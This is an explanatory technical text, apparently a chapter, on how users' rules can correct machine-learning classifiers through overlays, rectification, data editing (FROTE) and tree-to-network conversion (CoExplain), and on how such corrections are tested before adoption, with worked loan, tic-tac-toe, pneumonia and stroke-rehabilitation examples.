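If the user's rules are reliable, then in any case they cover, the user can accept a prediction that agrees with them and reject one that contradicts them. CRIL's *Rectification for Decision Trees* gives a loan example in which the tree approves a client whose annual income is above 20 and no higher than 30, in the example's units. The bank must turn down anyone with an income below 30, so a bank employee disagrees, and the software corrects the tree to obey this rule.

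Cases that no rule covers are harder, but the model's reason can still help. Suppose the tree approves a client with an income of 40 because the client has a permanent job. The employee's rule doesn't apply to this client, so it can't show whether the prediction is right. But the same reason would also justify approving someone with a permanent job and an income of 25, which the rule forbids. The employee can therefore reject the reason as too broad and leave the prediction open. If the reason contradicts none of the employee's rules, it is a candidate for a new rule, but it is untested and could still be false.

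The CRIL researchers concluded from their experiments that the protocol can be valuable in practice. A later study by the same group, *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how much reliable rules can add. Giving rules priority over a random forest wherever they applied improved predictions on 12 of 13 datasets. The gain was usually small, though it could exceed 10%. The rules came from a data-mining program that kept only those that held without exception in the available data, so the results don't show how well people's rules would do.

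The same study found that background knowledge can make explanations much shorter. If that knowledge includes the rule that anyone over 60 is also over 25, an explanation that includes the first condition can leave out the second. Audemard and colleagues mined many less obvious rules of this kind and shortened some explanations by more than 96%. A user's knowledge could therefore help before any disagreement, by removing conditions the user would otherwise have to read and compare.

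The protocol works only if the user's rules are as reliable as it assumes. If they are not, a system that gives them priority repeats the user's mistakes in every case the rules cover.

### Whose information should prevail

Most systems that accept reasons from people do not dispute them. In argument-based machine learning, a person attaches an argument to a labelled case, and the learner looks for a hypothesis consistent with it. Baskar and colleagues point out that the learner never refutes the argument. The same is true of Teso and Kersting's framework, in which users correct a learner's explanations, and ACUITY assumes that the expert's predictions are always correct. One of the few machines to dispute a human explanation was a 2004 "robot scientist", which found that an accepted account of yeast metabolism was incomplete.

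Models of argument in conversation give the two sides more equal rights to object. Baskar and colleagues compare PXP with a model that Madumal and colleagues (2019) derived from transcripts of people questioning and explaining. In that model, both sides can dispute an explanation, and the questioner can ask repeated follow-up questions. But the explainer never revises its hypothesis, so even a successful argument doesn't change the basis of its later answers. PXP allows revision but not repeated follow-up questions.

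Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, argue that the right answer depends on where the system is in its life. They draw on a branch of logic that studies how a set of beliefs should change when new information contradicts it. The existing information consists of recorded cases with the model's outputs, together with general rules that explain those outputs. The user supplies a new rule, and the system has to fit the two together. They distinguish three settings:

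| | Development | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives feedback | One user, such as a developer | A small group, such as domain experts | A large body of users |
| What has priority | The feedback | Neither | The existing information |
| What may change | Existing rules and recorded cases | Existing rules and the feedback | The feedback only |

The loan officer from the earlier example proposed approving anyone with ten years in the same job. This rule conflicted with eight recorded refusals due to missed payments, and with the surrogate's rule that debts of at least 10,000 lead to refusal. During development, the officer's rule would take precedence, and the system would change the eight refusals to approvals. During evaluation, the system might keep the recorded cases, restrict the officer's rule to people with no missed payments, and add an exception to the surrogate's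 rule about debts.

After deployment, the officer's rule would have no effect. The surrogate already approves everyone with debts below 10,000 and refuses everyone else, so feedback cannot change any decision in a system that gives these rules priority. Feedback can change decisions in such a system only if the existing rules are incomplete.

Rago and Martinez test several principles from the theory against these settings. "Success" requires the system to accept every new rule in full, which suits development but would be reckless with thousands of unknown users. "Relevance" lets the system delete an old rule only if that rule contributes to a contradiction. "Uniformity" requires that if two new rules clash with exactly the same parts of the existing information, the system keeps the same parts in either case. Two officers who make equivalent objections in different words would then get the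 same result. Rago and Martinez want both relevance and uniformity in all three settings.

Rago and Martinez also want consistent information to stay consistent after new feedback. This principle places little constraint on a system that starts out inconsistent, as any system with an imperfect surrogate does. In the bank example, the surrogate's rules already contradict the network's recorded decisions for ten applicants. Rago and Martinez would allow for this by measuring each rule's coherence with the model, which Ribeiro and colleagues call precision in their Anchors method.

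The surrogate approves 60 applicants, and the network approves 54 of them, so the approval rule's coherence is 0.90. The refusal rule's coherence is also 0.90, since the network refuses 36 of the 40 applicants that rule covers. A designer could set a minimum coherence for every rule, and reject or narrow any feedback that would take a rule below it.

Accepting only part of a user's rule can do harm. Rago and Martinez warn that a system might take a rule about a whole population and apply it only to an ethnic minority. A system that narrows feedback should therefore show the user the narrowed version and ask for approval.

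Rago and Martinez's account is theoretical, with no experiments on users, and it handles one rule at a time. Each accepted correction changes only the logical description of the model, not the network that makes the loan decisions, so the description can move further from the network. Rago and Martinez suggest measuring this distance and using it to decide when to retrain the model.

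## How a user's rule changes the model's decisions

Editing a surrogate's rules does not change the bank's network, because the network takes no input from the surrogate. The loan officer could delete every rule, and the network would still approve the same 58 applicants out of 100. The bank could replace the network with the edited surrogate, but it would lose whatever the surrogate left out, such as the effect of missed payments.

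Researchers have tried several ways to make a model's decisions reflect feedback rules, which are rules that users have written or edited. An overlay leaves the model unchanged and uses the rules to adjust its outputs. Rectification rewrites the model's logic so that its decisions follow a rule. Other systems change the training data to fit the rule and retrain the model, or turn the rule into a neural network and train that.

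| Method | What it needs | When it takes effect | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | The model's predictions and rules that explain them | At the next case | The model |
| Rectification | The model in logical form, such as a decision tree | Once software has rebuilt the model | Every decision the user's rule does not cover |
| Changed data and retraining | The training data and the learning algorithm | After one or more rounds of training | The learning algorithm, though any decision may change |
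| Rule turned into a network | A complete rule for the task, plus data to improve it | On conversion, and again after training | Only the parts of the rule that the user locks |

### A layer of rules over the model

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that acts on users' rules, designed for cases where a policy changes faster than the data. Suppose a bank has approved applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree, and now lowers the age limit to 26. A model trained on the old decisions will keep refusing 28-year-olds until the bank has enough new records to retrain it. With the system's overlay, a user can change 30 to 26 in the displayed rule, and the change applies to the next applicant.

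For each edit, the overlay stores the original clause, the edited clause and a way of altering cases that fall between the two. It then handles a new case as follows:

1. The model makes its prediction. A set of rules that BRCG has learned from the model's outputs supplies the clause that explains it.
2. The overlay looks for a stored edit of that clause. If it finds none, it checks the other stored edits, because a loosened rule can cover cases that the original did not.
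3. If the case meets the edited clause, the required outcome is the one in the user's rule. If the case meets only the original clause, the required outcome is the opposite.
4. If the model's prediction already matches the required outcome, the overlay returns it. Otherwise the overlay alters the case so that it falls on the other side of the original clause's limit, and runs the model again.

For a 28-year-old who meets the other conditions, the overlay would change the age to 31 and run the model again. Under a "soft" constraint, it returns the model's new answer. Under a "hard" constraint, it returns the outcome the user's rule requires, even if the model's new answer differs.

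The choice between hard and soft constraints would have mattered to the loan officer, whose clause approved eight people the network had refused for missed payments. The officer could instead edit the surrogate's refusal rule so that debts of at least 10,000 lead to refusal only for people with less than ten years in the same job. For those eight applicants, the overlay would lower the debts to 9,999 and run the network again. The network would still refuse them because of the missed payments. A soft constraint would let those refusals stand, while a hard constraint would approve all eight. Soft constraints therefore preserve knowledge that the user can't see, but they can't guarantee that the model meets a legal requirement.

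The soft version also depends on the quality of the explanation. Daly and colleagues assume that the limits in the displayed clauses approximate the model's own. If the displayed limit is 30 but the network only starts approving people at 33, changing an applicant's age to 31 won't change the decision. Categories can make decisions inconsistent. If a user changes "master's degree" to "doctorate" in an approval rule, the overlay randomly assigns applicants with a master's degree another level of education so that they no longer match the rule, which means two identical applicants could get different decisions.

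### Two edits to the centre rule

Suppose the model is the centre rule, which is right on 606 of the 958 tic-tac-toe boards, and the interface offers a line of three as a ready-made condition. The user adds "unless X has no line of three". X holds the centre without a line on 92 boards, and the overlay changes the prediction on all of them to "X does not win", which raises the number of correct predictions to 698. Hard and soft constraints give the same result here because taking the centre square away from X is enough to change this model's answer.

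The model still misses the 260 games that X won without the centre, because an exception can only withdraw predictions of a win.

A different edit would make the predictions much worse. If the user replaces "X holds the centre" with the top-row clause, 446 boards meet the original clause but not the edited one. Under step 3, the overlay requires the opposite outcome for all of them, although X won 354. Correct predictions fall to 410, the same score as when the top-row clause replaced the model's whole rule. If the user had written "X has three in a row" instead, the same procedure would have predicted all 958 boards correctly. This kind of overlay works well when users state the whole condition they are editing, but badly when they give partial reasons, as people normally do in conversation.

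### How well the overlay worked

Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on datasets about tic-tac-toe, bank marketing, breast cancer and forged banknotes. The underlying model was logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence for each outcome. They simulated the user with a set of BRCG rules rather than recruiting people. Whenever the model's reason differed from the corresponding rule, they added that rule to the overlay as feedback. BRCG had learned these rules from the whole dataset, including the cases held back for testing, and the rules were 90.3% to 99.2% accurate. The results therefore show how the overlay can perform when the user is exceptionally well informed.

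In the first experiment, the researchers trained the model on 20% of the data and retrained it after each further 20%. They repeated this 50 times with the data in different orders. Soft constraints improved accuracy between rounds of retraining, and in most cases did better than hard ones. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where a few rules determine every outcome, so a system that strictly applies them has little to gain from also using the model's predictions.

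In the second experiment, the overlay's model was trained on only the first 20% of the data, while a comparison model without an overlay kept retraining. This made relatively little difference for banknotes, but in tic-tac-toe the comparison model overtook the soft overlay after its first retraining.

The third experiment compared rules with labels. Both systems started from a model trained on 2% of the data, which for tic-tac-toe is about 19 boards. In each of 20 rounds, an active learning program picked the ten cases the model was least certain about. One system received the labels for these cases and retrained. The other received both labels and rules for the same cases but kept its original model. The soft overlay soon fell behind because it consulted this model, which was too weak to help much. The hard overlay quickly outperformed the retrained model, though writing a good rule would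 take a person longer than supplying a label.

Daly and colleagues suggest comparing the results of hard and soft constraints to tell when a model needs retraining. If the results start to differ greatly, the model has probably fallen too far behind current policy.

Programs can also write patches. *Efficient Constrained Graph Search for Post-hoc Error Correction in Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes a search for a short list of conditions that corrects some of a fixed classifier's errors, with a limit on how many correct predictions the list may make wrong. Patches accumulate whether people or programs write them, and a model with dozens of exceptions becomes hard to maintain.

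### Rewriting the model to obey a rule

Rectification builds the user's rule into the model. Coste-Marquis and Marquis introduced the operation in *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings* (2021) and worked it out for yes-or-no decisions in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers* (2023). Rectification assumes that the user's rules are more reliable than the model. Its main requirements are that the new model must follow the rules wherever they give a consistent answer and keep the old decision everywhere else. For yes-or-no decisions, Coste-Marquis and Marquis prove that only one operation meets all of their requirements.

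With a single rule the operation is very simple, as Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), in *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, show:

- For a rule "if C, then yes", the new model answers yes when the old model did or C holds.
- For a rule "if C, then no", the new model answers yes when the old model did and C does not hold.

The table applies this to the centre model.

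| Rule the user sends | Wins predicted correctly | Other boards predicted correctly | Total out of 958 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 366 | 240 | 606 |
| If X has the top row, X wins | 432 | 240 | 672 |
| If X has no line of three, X does not win | 366 | 332 | 698 |
| If X has a line of three, X wins | 626 | 240 | 866 |
| Both rules about lines of three | 626 | 332 | 958 |

The top-row clause lowered the score with the overlay but raised it with rectification, because rectification applies the clause only to boards with a complete top row and keeps the centre rule for all other boards.

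Because rectification leaves every other decision alone, it also preserves the model's other mistakes. Coste-Marquis and Marquis give the example of Alice, a bank employee whose software approves high-income customers who have never repaid a loan and low-income customers who have debts. Alice's own rules are that a low-income customer with no debts can have a loan and that a customer who has never repaid a loan can't. Rectification changes the decision for four of the eight possible combinations of income, repayment history and debts. Alice's rules contradict each other about low-income customers who have no debts and have never repaid a loan, so the old decision to refuse them stands.

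The corrected software approves exactly those customers who have a low income and have repaid a loan. It refuses customers with a high income who have repaid a loan. That is absurd for a bank, but the old software refused them too, and Alice had no rule about them.

Coste-Marquis and Marquis contrast rectification with the usual remedy of adding the corrected case to the training data and learning a new model. Unlike rectification, retraining may still leave that case wrong, even if the new model is as simple as a decision tree, and may change decisions on cases nobody complained about.

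The guarantee is only that the model will follow the user's rule, which can be wrong. CRIL's documentation for its rectification software includes an example with records of 6,172 criminal defendants. A decision tree wrongly predicts that one defendant will not reoffend within two years. The tree's sufficient reason is that the person has no prior offences, has a score factor of zero and is not under 25. The example then assumes the user knows that everyone who fits this description should get the opposite prediction, and corrects the tree to match. This fixes the defendant's prediction, but the only evidence the documentation gives for the new rule is that one error. A user who reverses the prediction for everyone who fits a description because of one error could make hundreds of correct predictions wrong.

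Rectification needs a model that software can write out as logic, such as a decision tree, a random forest, or boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. For a random forest, the software corrects each tree separately. In the reoffending example, adding the rule increased the tree from 1,079 nodes to 3,559, and removing impossible and redundant branches then reduced it to 619. Rago and Martinez designed their own method for the harder case where nobody has a complete logical description of the classifier.

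The same operation can repair a surrogate. Audemard and colleagues start with a small decision tree that imitates a boosted tree. Each time the two disagree on a case, a program finds a sufficient reason for the boosted tree's output and uses it to correct the small tree. In their experiments, this worked better than retraining the small tree, though the corrected tree can grow considerably. Correcting the small tree changes the explanation to fit the model, which is the right repair when a user objects to a reason the model never used.

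### Changing the data and training again

All four designers of the overlay later worked on a way to get a rule into the model by retraining. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) edits the training data instead of the model, so it works with any learning algorithm that produces a classifier from a table of cases. AIMEE, the rule-editing tool for developers, uses FROTE to turn edited rules into a new model.

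In the bank example, the old records contain people aged 27 to 30 who met the other conditions and whom the bank refused. FROTE can relabel these cases as approvals, delete them or leave them alone if the bank does not want anyone to alter its records. It then adds synthetic cases in four steps:

1. It picks real cases that the rule covers. If there are fewer than six, it drops conditions from the rule, as few as possible, until there are enough.
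2. It combines each case with similar ones. For a number such as income, it picks a random value between those of the case and one neighbour. For a category, it takes the most common value among the neighbours.
3. It adjusts the result where necessary so that it meets the full rule, and gives it the outcome the rule requires.
4. It retrains the model with the new cases and keeps them if a score improves. Otherwise it discards them and tries again.

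Dropping conditions in step 1 lets FROTE handle policies that have no precedent in the data. For example, if the bank has no records of people aged 27 to 30, FROTE can start from older applicants with a master's degree and a good income and generate younger versions of them.

The score combines obedience to the rules with performance elsewhere:

Score = share of cases covered × agreement with the rules + share not covered × F1 on those cases

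F1 measures accuracy by balancing precision against the share of true cases the model finds. Suppose the rules cover 15% of cases, and retraining raises agreement with the rules from 40% to 90% but lowers F1 elsewhere from 0.82 to 0.80. The overall score, which weights agreement and F1 by the share of cases each applies to, rises from 0.757 to 0.815 because the gain in agreement outweighs the small loss in F1.

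While searching, FROTE weights the two parts equally because the number of future cases the rules will cover is unknown. It would therefore accept a batch of synthetic cases that raised agreement on the 15% by ten points but lowered F1 on the other 85% by nine. Alkan and colleagues found no significant loss outside the rules in their main comparisons, but they report a point beyond which the losses from adding cases exceed the gains.

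They tested FROTE on eight datasets with three learning algorithms. To imitate users, they randomly altered rules that BRCG had learned from a model, for example by reversing a comparison. FROTE improved the score more than relabelling alone, and the difference was largest when the training data contained no cases covered by the rules. They also compared FROTE with both forms of overlay, using three rules at a time and 50 runs. The figures are average changes in the score from the original model.

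| Dataset and model | Soft overlay | Hard overlay | FROTE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | −0.008 | −0.237 | +0.030 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Breast cancer, boosted trees | +0.006 | −0.207 | +0.033 |
| Mushrooms, logistic regression | +0.001 | −0.158 | +0.014 |
| Mushrooms, random forest | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
| Mushrooms, boosted trees | −0.017 | −0.150 | +0.009 |

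The hard overlay followed the rules more closely than the soft one but did very badly on cases outside them. Alkan and colleagues attribute this to rules that differed too much from the model. The harm may have arisen because the overlay reverses the prediction for every case that meets the original clause but not the edited one, as it did for 446 tic-tac-toe boards. The comparison is somewhat unfair to overlays, because Daly and colleagues recommend them for small adjustments, such as a new age limit, and random alterations to a rule are rarely that small.

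FROTE's gains are small, between one and four points, and the experiments allowed up to 200 rounds of retraining to achieve them, along with synthetic cases amounting to half of the original dataset. Conflicts between rules must also be resolved before the process starts. If two experts disagree about some cases, the designer can remove those cases from both rules, give them a blend of the two outcomes or ask the experts to agree.

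More data cannot teach a model something it cannot represent. If the tic-tac-toe model can only take the centre square into account, it will never learn the exception about lines of three. Relabelling would not help either, because the tic-tac-toe records are already correct. An overlay or rectification would still fix the 92 boards.

### Turning a rule into a neural network

In earlier interviews, Chen and colleagues found that people had a lot of trouble with thresholds. In CoExplain, they use the user's rule as the model's starting point. They convert the user's decision tree into a neural network that gives the same answers, then train the network to improve on them. The user sees only a tree on a canvas, never the network.

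Suppose the user draws a tree with two tests. If an applicant's income is at least 40 (in thousands), the tree predicts "will repay". If not, it tests whether the applicant has held the same job for at least five years, and predicts "will repay" if so and "will not repay" otherwise.

Each test becomes a pair of neurons, one that is on when the applicant passes and one that is on when the applicant fails:

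Income passed: a₁ = step(income − 40)

Income failed: a₂ = step(40 − income)

Job passed: a₃ = step(years − 5)

Job failed: a₄ = step(5 − years)

The step function is 1 if the applicant is on the right side of the threshold and 0 otherwise. The next layer has a neuron for each path through the tree. A path with two conditions, p and q, needs an "and", which the network calculates as max(0, p + q − 1). This is 1 if both are 1, and 0 if either is 0.

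Path 1 (income passed) = a₁

Path 2 (income failed, job passed) = max(0, a₂ + a₃ − 1)

Path 3 (income failed, job failed) = max(0, a₂ + a₄ − 1)

The last layer joins paths that lead to the same outcome. This is an "or", which the network calculates as a sum with a maximum of 1:

Will repay = min(1, path 1 + path 2)

Will not repay = min(1, path 3)

(These equations follow the paper's matrices. Its prose describes path 2 as if the applicant had passed both tests.)

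With the step function, the network reproduces the tree exactly. But training works by making small changes and measuring their effect, and a small shift in a threshold usually leaves every 0 and 1 as it was. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the step with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid equals 0.5 at the threshold. The table shows both versions applied to two hypothetical applicants. Applicant A earns 39 and has seven years in the job. Applicant B earns 39.5 and has four and a half years, just short of both thresholds.

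| | A, step | A, sigmoid | B, step | B, sigmoid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income passed | 0 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.378 |
| Income failed | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.622 |
| Job passed | 1 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.378 |
| Job failed | 0 | 0.119 | 1 | 0.622 |
| Path 1 | 0 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.378 |
| Path 2 | 1 | 0.612 | 0 | 0 |
| Path 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Will repay | 1 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.378 |
| Will not repay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.245 |

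The sigmoid only makes the answer less certain for applicant A, but it changes the answer for applicant B. B narrowly fails both tests, so the tree predicts "will not repay". The network gives "will repay" the higher score because the two near misses add up to a pass.

A steeper curve reduces the problem. If the network multiplies each difference by ten before applying the sigmoid, B's scores become 0.007 for "will repay" and 0.987 for "will not repay", which matches the tree's decision. But an applicant two years from the job threshold then has almost no influence on where training moves that threshold. Steepness also depends on the units, so measuring income in single dollars would make the income test a thousand times steeper without changing the job test. The conversion is therefore exact for the step function and approximate for the network that CoExplain trains, with errors most likely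 near the thresholds.

### Improving the rule without losing it

Users can ask CoExplain for two kinds of help. Threshold enhancement lets training adjust only the thresholds, so the income limit might move from 40 to 42 while the tree keeps its shape. A user who is sure of a threshold can lock it. Topology enhancement lets training change every connection in the network, including those of spare neurons, which start at zero and have no effect until training changes them. The new network may contain relationships that the original tree could not express.

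After topology enhancement, the network no longer corresponds to the user's tree, so CoExplain trains a new tree on the network's outputs and shows the user that tree instead. The new tree is a surrogate, so the warnings about surrogates apply to it. Its average fidelity in the user study was between 96.5% and 97.5%. Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that lower fidelity led to worse edits, though fidelity hardly varied.

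Training on data alone could sweep away everything the user wrote. CoExplain therefore makes the following loss as small as possible:

Loss = data loss + λ₁ × behaviour loss + λ₂ × structure loss

Data loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the true outcomes. Behaviour loss measures how far the new tree's predictions are from those of the user's tree. The stated purpose of structure loss is to keep the new tree close to the user's, based on the number of insertions, deletions and changes that would turn one into the other. Training can't use this count directly, so CoExplain learns to estimate it from the network's settings. As printed, however, the structure loss is the error in that estimate, which would reward accurate estimates instead of similar trees.

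The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders. Suppose the user's original rule has a data loss of 0.50 and a behaviour loss of zero, while a revision has a data loss of 0.35 and a behaviour loss of 0.30. Leaving structure aside, if λ₁ is 0.2, the revision's total loss is 0.41, below the original's 0.50, so the revision replaces the user's rule. If λ₁ is 1, the revision's total is 0.65 and the user's rule stays.

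### Reading, editing and co-editing compared

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people from a university, aged 19 to 30. Fifteen could only read the AI's rules, 14 could edit them by hand and 14 could edit them with CoExplain's help. Everyone worked on income, house prices and heart disease, with 20 cases for each. For every case, participants predicted the AI's output first without seeing its rules and then with the rules in view.

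To create a disagreement, the researchers split each dataset in two. They split the income and heart disease data by sex, and the house price data by the age of the house. The original AI learned from one part, and participants received a guideline rule based on the other. This rule served as their background knowledge and their starting point for editing.

| Measure | Read-only | Edited by hand | CoExplain |
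|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted the AI correctly without, then with rules: income | 66.6%, 77.1% | 80.6%, 87.5% | 81.4%, 91.9% |
| The same for house prices | 61.6%, 61.9% | 82.5%, 89.6% | 80.6%, 87.6% |
| The same for heart disease | 60.5%, 74.4% | 89.2%, 92.8% | 84.4%, 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the original AI's kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
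| Edits separating the AI's tree from the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Edits made by the participant | none | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Minutes spent editing | none | 7.18 | 3.36 |

People who could edit predicted the AI much better than people who could only read, and the two editing groups did not differ significantly. The editors also rated their own understanding higher. Chen and colleagues explain this by the generation effect, the finding that people better remember material they produce themselves.

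Part of the gain has a simpler explanation. The editors predicted an AI built from their own rules, while the readers predicted an unfamiliar one. One editor said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The result shows that people can anticipate a model they have shaped, which is valuable, but not that editing taught them how the original AI worked. A fairer test of learning would have both groups predict the same model.

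On the kind of data that the original AI had learned from, rules edited by hand were 19 percentage points less accurate than the AI, and CoExplain recovered about half of that loss. Chen and colleagues call its performance near-optimal, which seems too strong given the remaining nine-point gap. On data that fit the guideline, both editing groups did better than the original AI, though the overall effect of explanation type was not statistically significant. The study's design made some of this pattern inevitable, because people who started from the guideline were bound to move the AI towards it and away from its training data. In practice too, an edit's effect on accuracy would depend on whether the user's knowledge or the training data better describes future cases.

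One participant's first tree for income was right on 66.0% of the training cases, and CoExplain raised this to 71.8% with four edits. The participant accepted these and made further changes, which lowered accuracy to 68.6%, and CoExplain brought it back up to 71.9%. After another round of co-editing, accuracy was 73.8%, and the participant stopped. Both times the participant changed an accepted version, the tree became less accurate on the data, although it may have made more sense to the participant.

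Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's edits. They welcomed new thresholds most readily on unfamiliar topics, such as normal heart rates, but objected when the system dropped features they considered important. One participant complained that the system had removed bathrooms and bedrooms from a rule about house prices.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much labelling would have achieved the same result. In a simulation with the heart disease data, a model retrained on labelled cases needed 148 labels to match CoExplain. At an earlier study's rate of 6.6 seconds per label, that would take about 16 minutes, compared with the 3.36 minutes people spent editing. The simulated labels came from the guideline tree, so the comparison measures how quickly each method conveys a rule that someone already has and excludes the time needed to work out a good one.

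The networks in the study had only about 150 neurons because the researchers limited trees to four levels so that people could read them. The conversion can also handle deeper trees, and one with ten levels would need 20,460 neurons. Nobody could edit such a tree as a whole, so Chen and colleagues suggest dividing large models into parts that people could edit separately.

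## Testing a correction before adopting it

The loan officer's clause approved eight people who had missed payments, and the officer would have seen no warning on the screen. A reasonable objection can produce a rule that is too broad, and two users can send rules that contradict each other. Before adopting a rule, someone needs to find out which cases it changes, how accurate it is on cases its author has not seen, and whether it conflicts with existing rules. Someone also has to approve the change and be able to undo it.

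### Which cases change

A rule often changes the decision in fewer cases than it covers. The top-row clause covers 78 tic-tac-toe boards, but adding it to the centre rule changes the prediction on only 66, because the centre rule already predicts a win on the other 12. A preview that listed only changed decisions would have shown the loan officer eight applicants, all with missed payments, and the officer could have narrowed the clause before submitting it. The rule editor in *AIMEE* similarly shows a readable comparison of the model before and after an edit.

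*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that also shows what kinds of people an edit affects. It works on generalized additive models, which score each feature, such as age, separately and add up the scores. Users see each feature's scores as a curve, which they can reshape to edit the model.

Physicians used the tool on a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. After age 100, the predicted risk dropped suddenly to about that of someone 30 years younger. The data included few patients that old, and the physicians feared that using the model would lead to these patients being denied care, so the team set their risk equal to that of slightly younger patients. The tool showed that the edit affected 28 patients in its sample, a disproportionate number of them women, who live longer on average.

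### Accuracy on other cases

An edit that affects few people barely changes overall accuracy. The edit for patients over 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004 across the sample of 5,000, or two patients. Both were among the 28 patients the edit affected, so 7% of that group went from a correct prediction to a wrong one. The model now predicted that both would die, but they had survived. GAM Changer can report accuracy for everyone, for the affected cases alone or for a chosen group, such as women.

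Good results on small groups of cases are also unreliable. If a rule is right in all eight of the cases it changes, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 31%. The cases should be new to the rule's author. Chen and colleagues gave people an accuracy figure to watch while they edited their rules, but someone who tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the best score is partly fitting the rule to the test. The physicians' sample came from the data used to train the pneumonia model, so they could use it to see the effects of an edit, but not as an independent test.

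Even a proper test on held-out records can give the wrong result if the records are misleading. The pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them sooner and more intensively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, those patients could lose the care that had kept them alive. The team removed asthma's effect on the prediction. This edit might lower the model's measured accuracy on old records, since patients with asthma did survive more often.

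The kind of error matters too. When editing a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a physician accepted more false alarms to miss fewer sick children. Wang and colleagues note that this choice might be reversed for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. A preview that combines both kinds of error in one number hides this trade-off.

### Warnings and previews in stroke rehabilitation

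Lee and Teo (2026), in *RuleEdit*, tested warnings and previews with people who assess patients recovering from a stroke. The patients were filmed raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. Assessors grade range of motion, which is how completely the patient makes the movement, and whether the patient compensates by lifting the shoulder or leaning the body.

A neural network graded each video from measurements of the joints. The system also ran three rules, each of which used two thresholds to divide one measurement into three grades. When the rules contradicted the network, the screen showed a warning. These disagreements identified the network's mistakes better than its own uncertainty did, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Several measures of uncertainty scored 0.46 to 0.49, and disagreement among three separately trained copies of the network scored 0.52.

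The 21 participants were nine therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation and 12 novices, who were students or other health professionals. They first graded videos unaided, then saw the network's grade, its confidence and the measurements that had influenced it most, and gave a final answer. Each participant made 14 of these decisions with warnings and 14 without, and the network was right in ten of each 14.

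| Share of cases | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaided grade was correct | 67.69% | 67.86% |
| Final grade was correct | 69.71% | 82.02% |
| Person accepted the network's grade when it was wrong | 58.39% | 37.86% |
| Person rejected the network's grade when it was right | 11.91% | 4.76% |
| Person switched from a correct grade to a wrong one | 12.72% | 4.72% |
| Final grade was wrong although the person or the network had been right | 16.46% | 4.80% |

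With warnings, people working with the network did 14.16 percentage points better than they had alone. Without warnings, the gain was about two points and not statistically significant. People without warnings did no better than if they had accepted every grade from the network, which would have made them right 71% of the time.

The third row of the table shows over-reliance (accepting a model's wrong outputs), and the fourth shows under-reliance (rejecting its right ones). Both fell, whereas a warning could easily have reduced over-reliance alone by making people suspicious of everything. Participants still accepted more than a third of the wrong grades. Each person saw only four wrong grades per condition, and the fall in over-reliance was not significant for the therapists or the novices taken separately.

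The rules may have helped because participants sided with them and they were better than the network, rather than because of the disagreement. In Lee and Teo's tests, the three rules alone scored 0.91, while the network scored between 0.81 and 0.83. However, the rules' score may be too high because the researchers selected them by their performance on held-out data, and the two scores may not use the same measure. A third condition, in which participants were shown the rules without the network, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

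### Edits that worked for one patient

In the second part of the study, participants corrected the system by relabeling a video, choosing a rule or moving a rule's thresholds. The network stayed the same, but the system averaged the network's output with the outputs of the rules, including the edited ones.

Participants always saw an edit's projected effect on performance before committing it. In one condition they also saw an embedding preview, a map based on the network's internal representation of the videos. Cases with similar representations lie close together on the map, and the preview showed how the cases and the centre of each grade would move. The study therefore compared two previews and had no condition without one.

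Lee and Teo later measured, in percentage points, how much the corrections changed performance on held-out data, first for the patient concerned and then when pooled across patients.

| Whose corrections, and where they applied | Projected performance only | With the embedding preview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone, same patient | +11.50 | +36.38 |
| Therapists, same patient | +11.20 | +33.89 |
| Novices, same patient | +11.92 | +38.88 |
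| Everyone, pooled | +2.38 | −5.05 |
| Therapists, pooled | +5.58 | −2.95 |
| Novices, pooled | 0.00 | −6.46 |

The map more than tripled the gain for the individual patient. A gain of 36 points is very large, and the choice of cases probably contributed to it. Participants edited cases where they disagreed with the network or where it was wrong, so there was more room for improvement than usual.

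When pooled, the corrections made with the embedding preview left the system about five points worse than before any edits, while those made without it still brought a small gain. Lee and Teo found a possible explanation when they retrained the network on everyone's corrected labels. Even in the best result, performance rose by only 1.99 points for range of motion and fell by 14.92 for compensation, an average loss of about 6.5 points. They point out that compensation has to be judged patient by patient. Whether a hand reached the mouth means much the same for everyone, but a raised shoulder may be a bad habit in one patient and ordinary posture in another.

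Suppose a rule reports compensation whenever the shoulder rises by more than 4 cm. One patient's shoulder always rises by 5 or 6 cm, so a therapist moves the threshold to 7 cm, which corrects the grades for six of that patient's ten videos. But in two of the ten videos from each of nine other patients, the shoulder rises by 5 or 6 cm because the patient really is compensating. The new threshold misses all 18 of these cases, so the edit corrects six grades and makes 18 others wrong.

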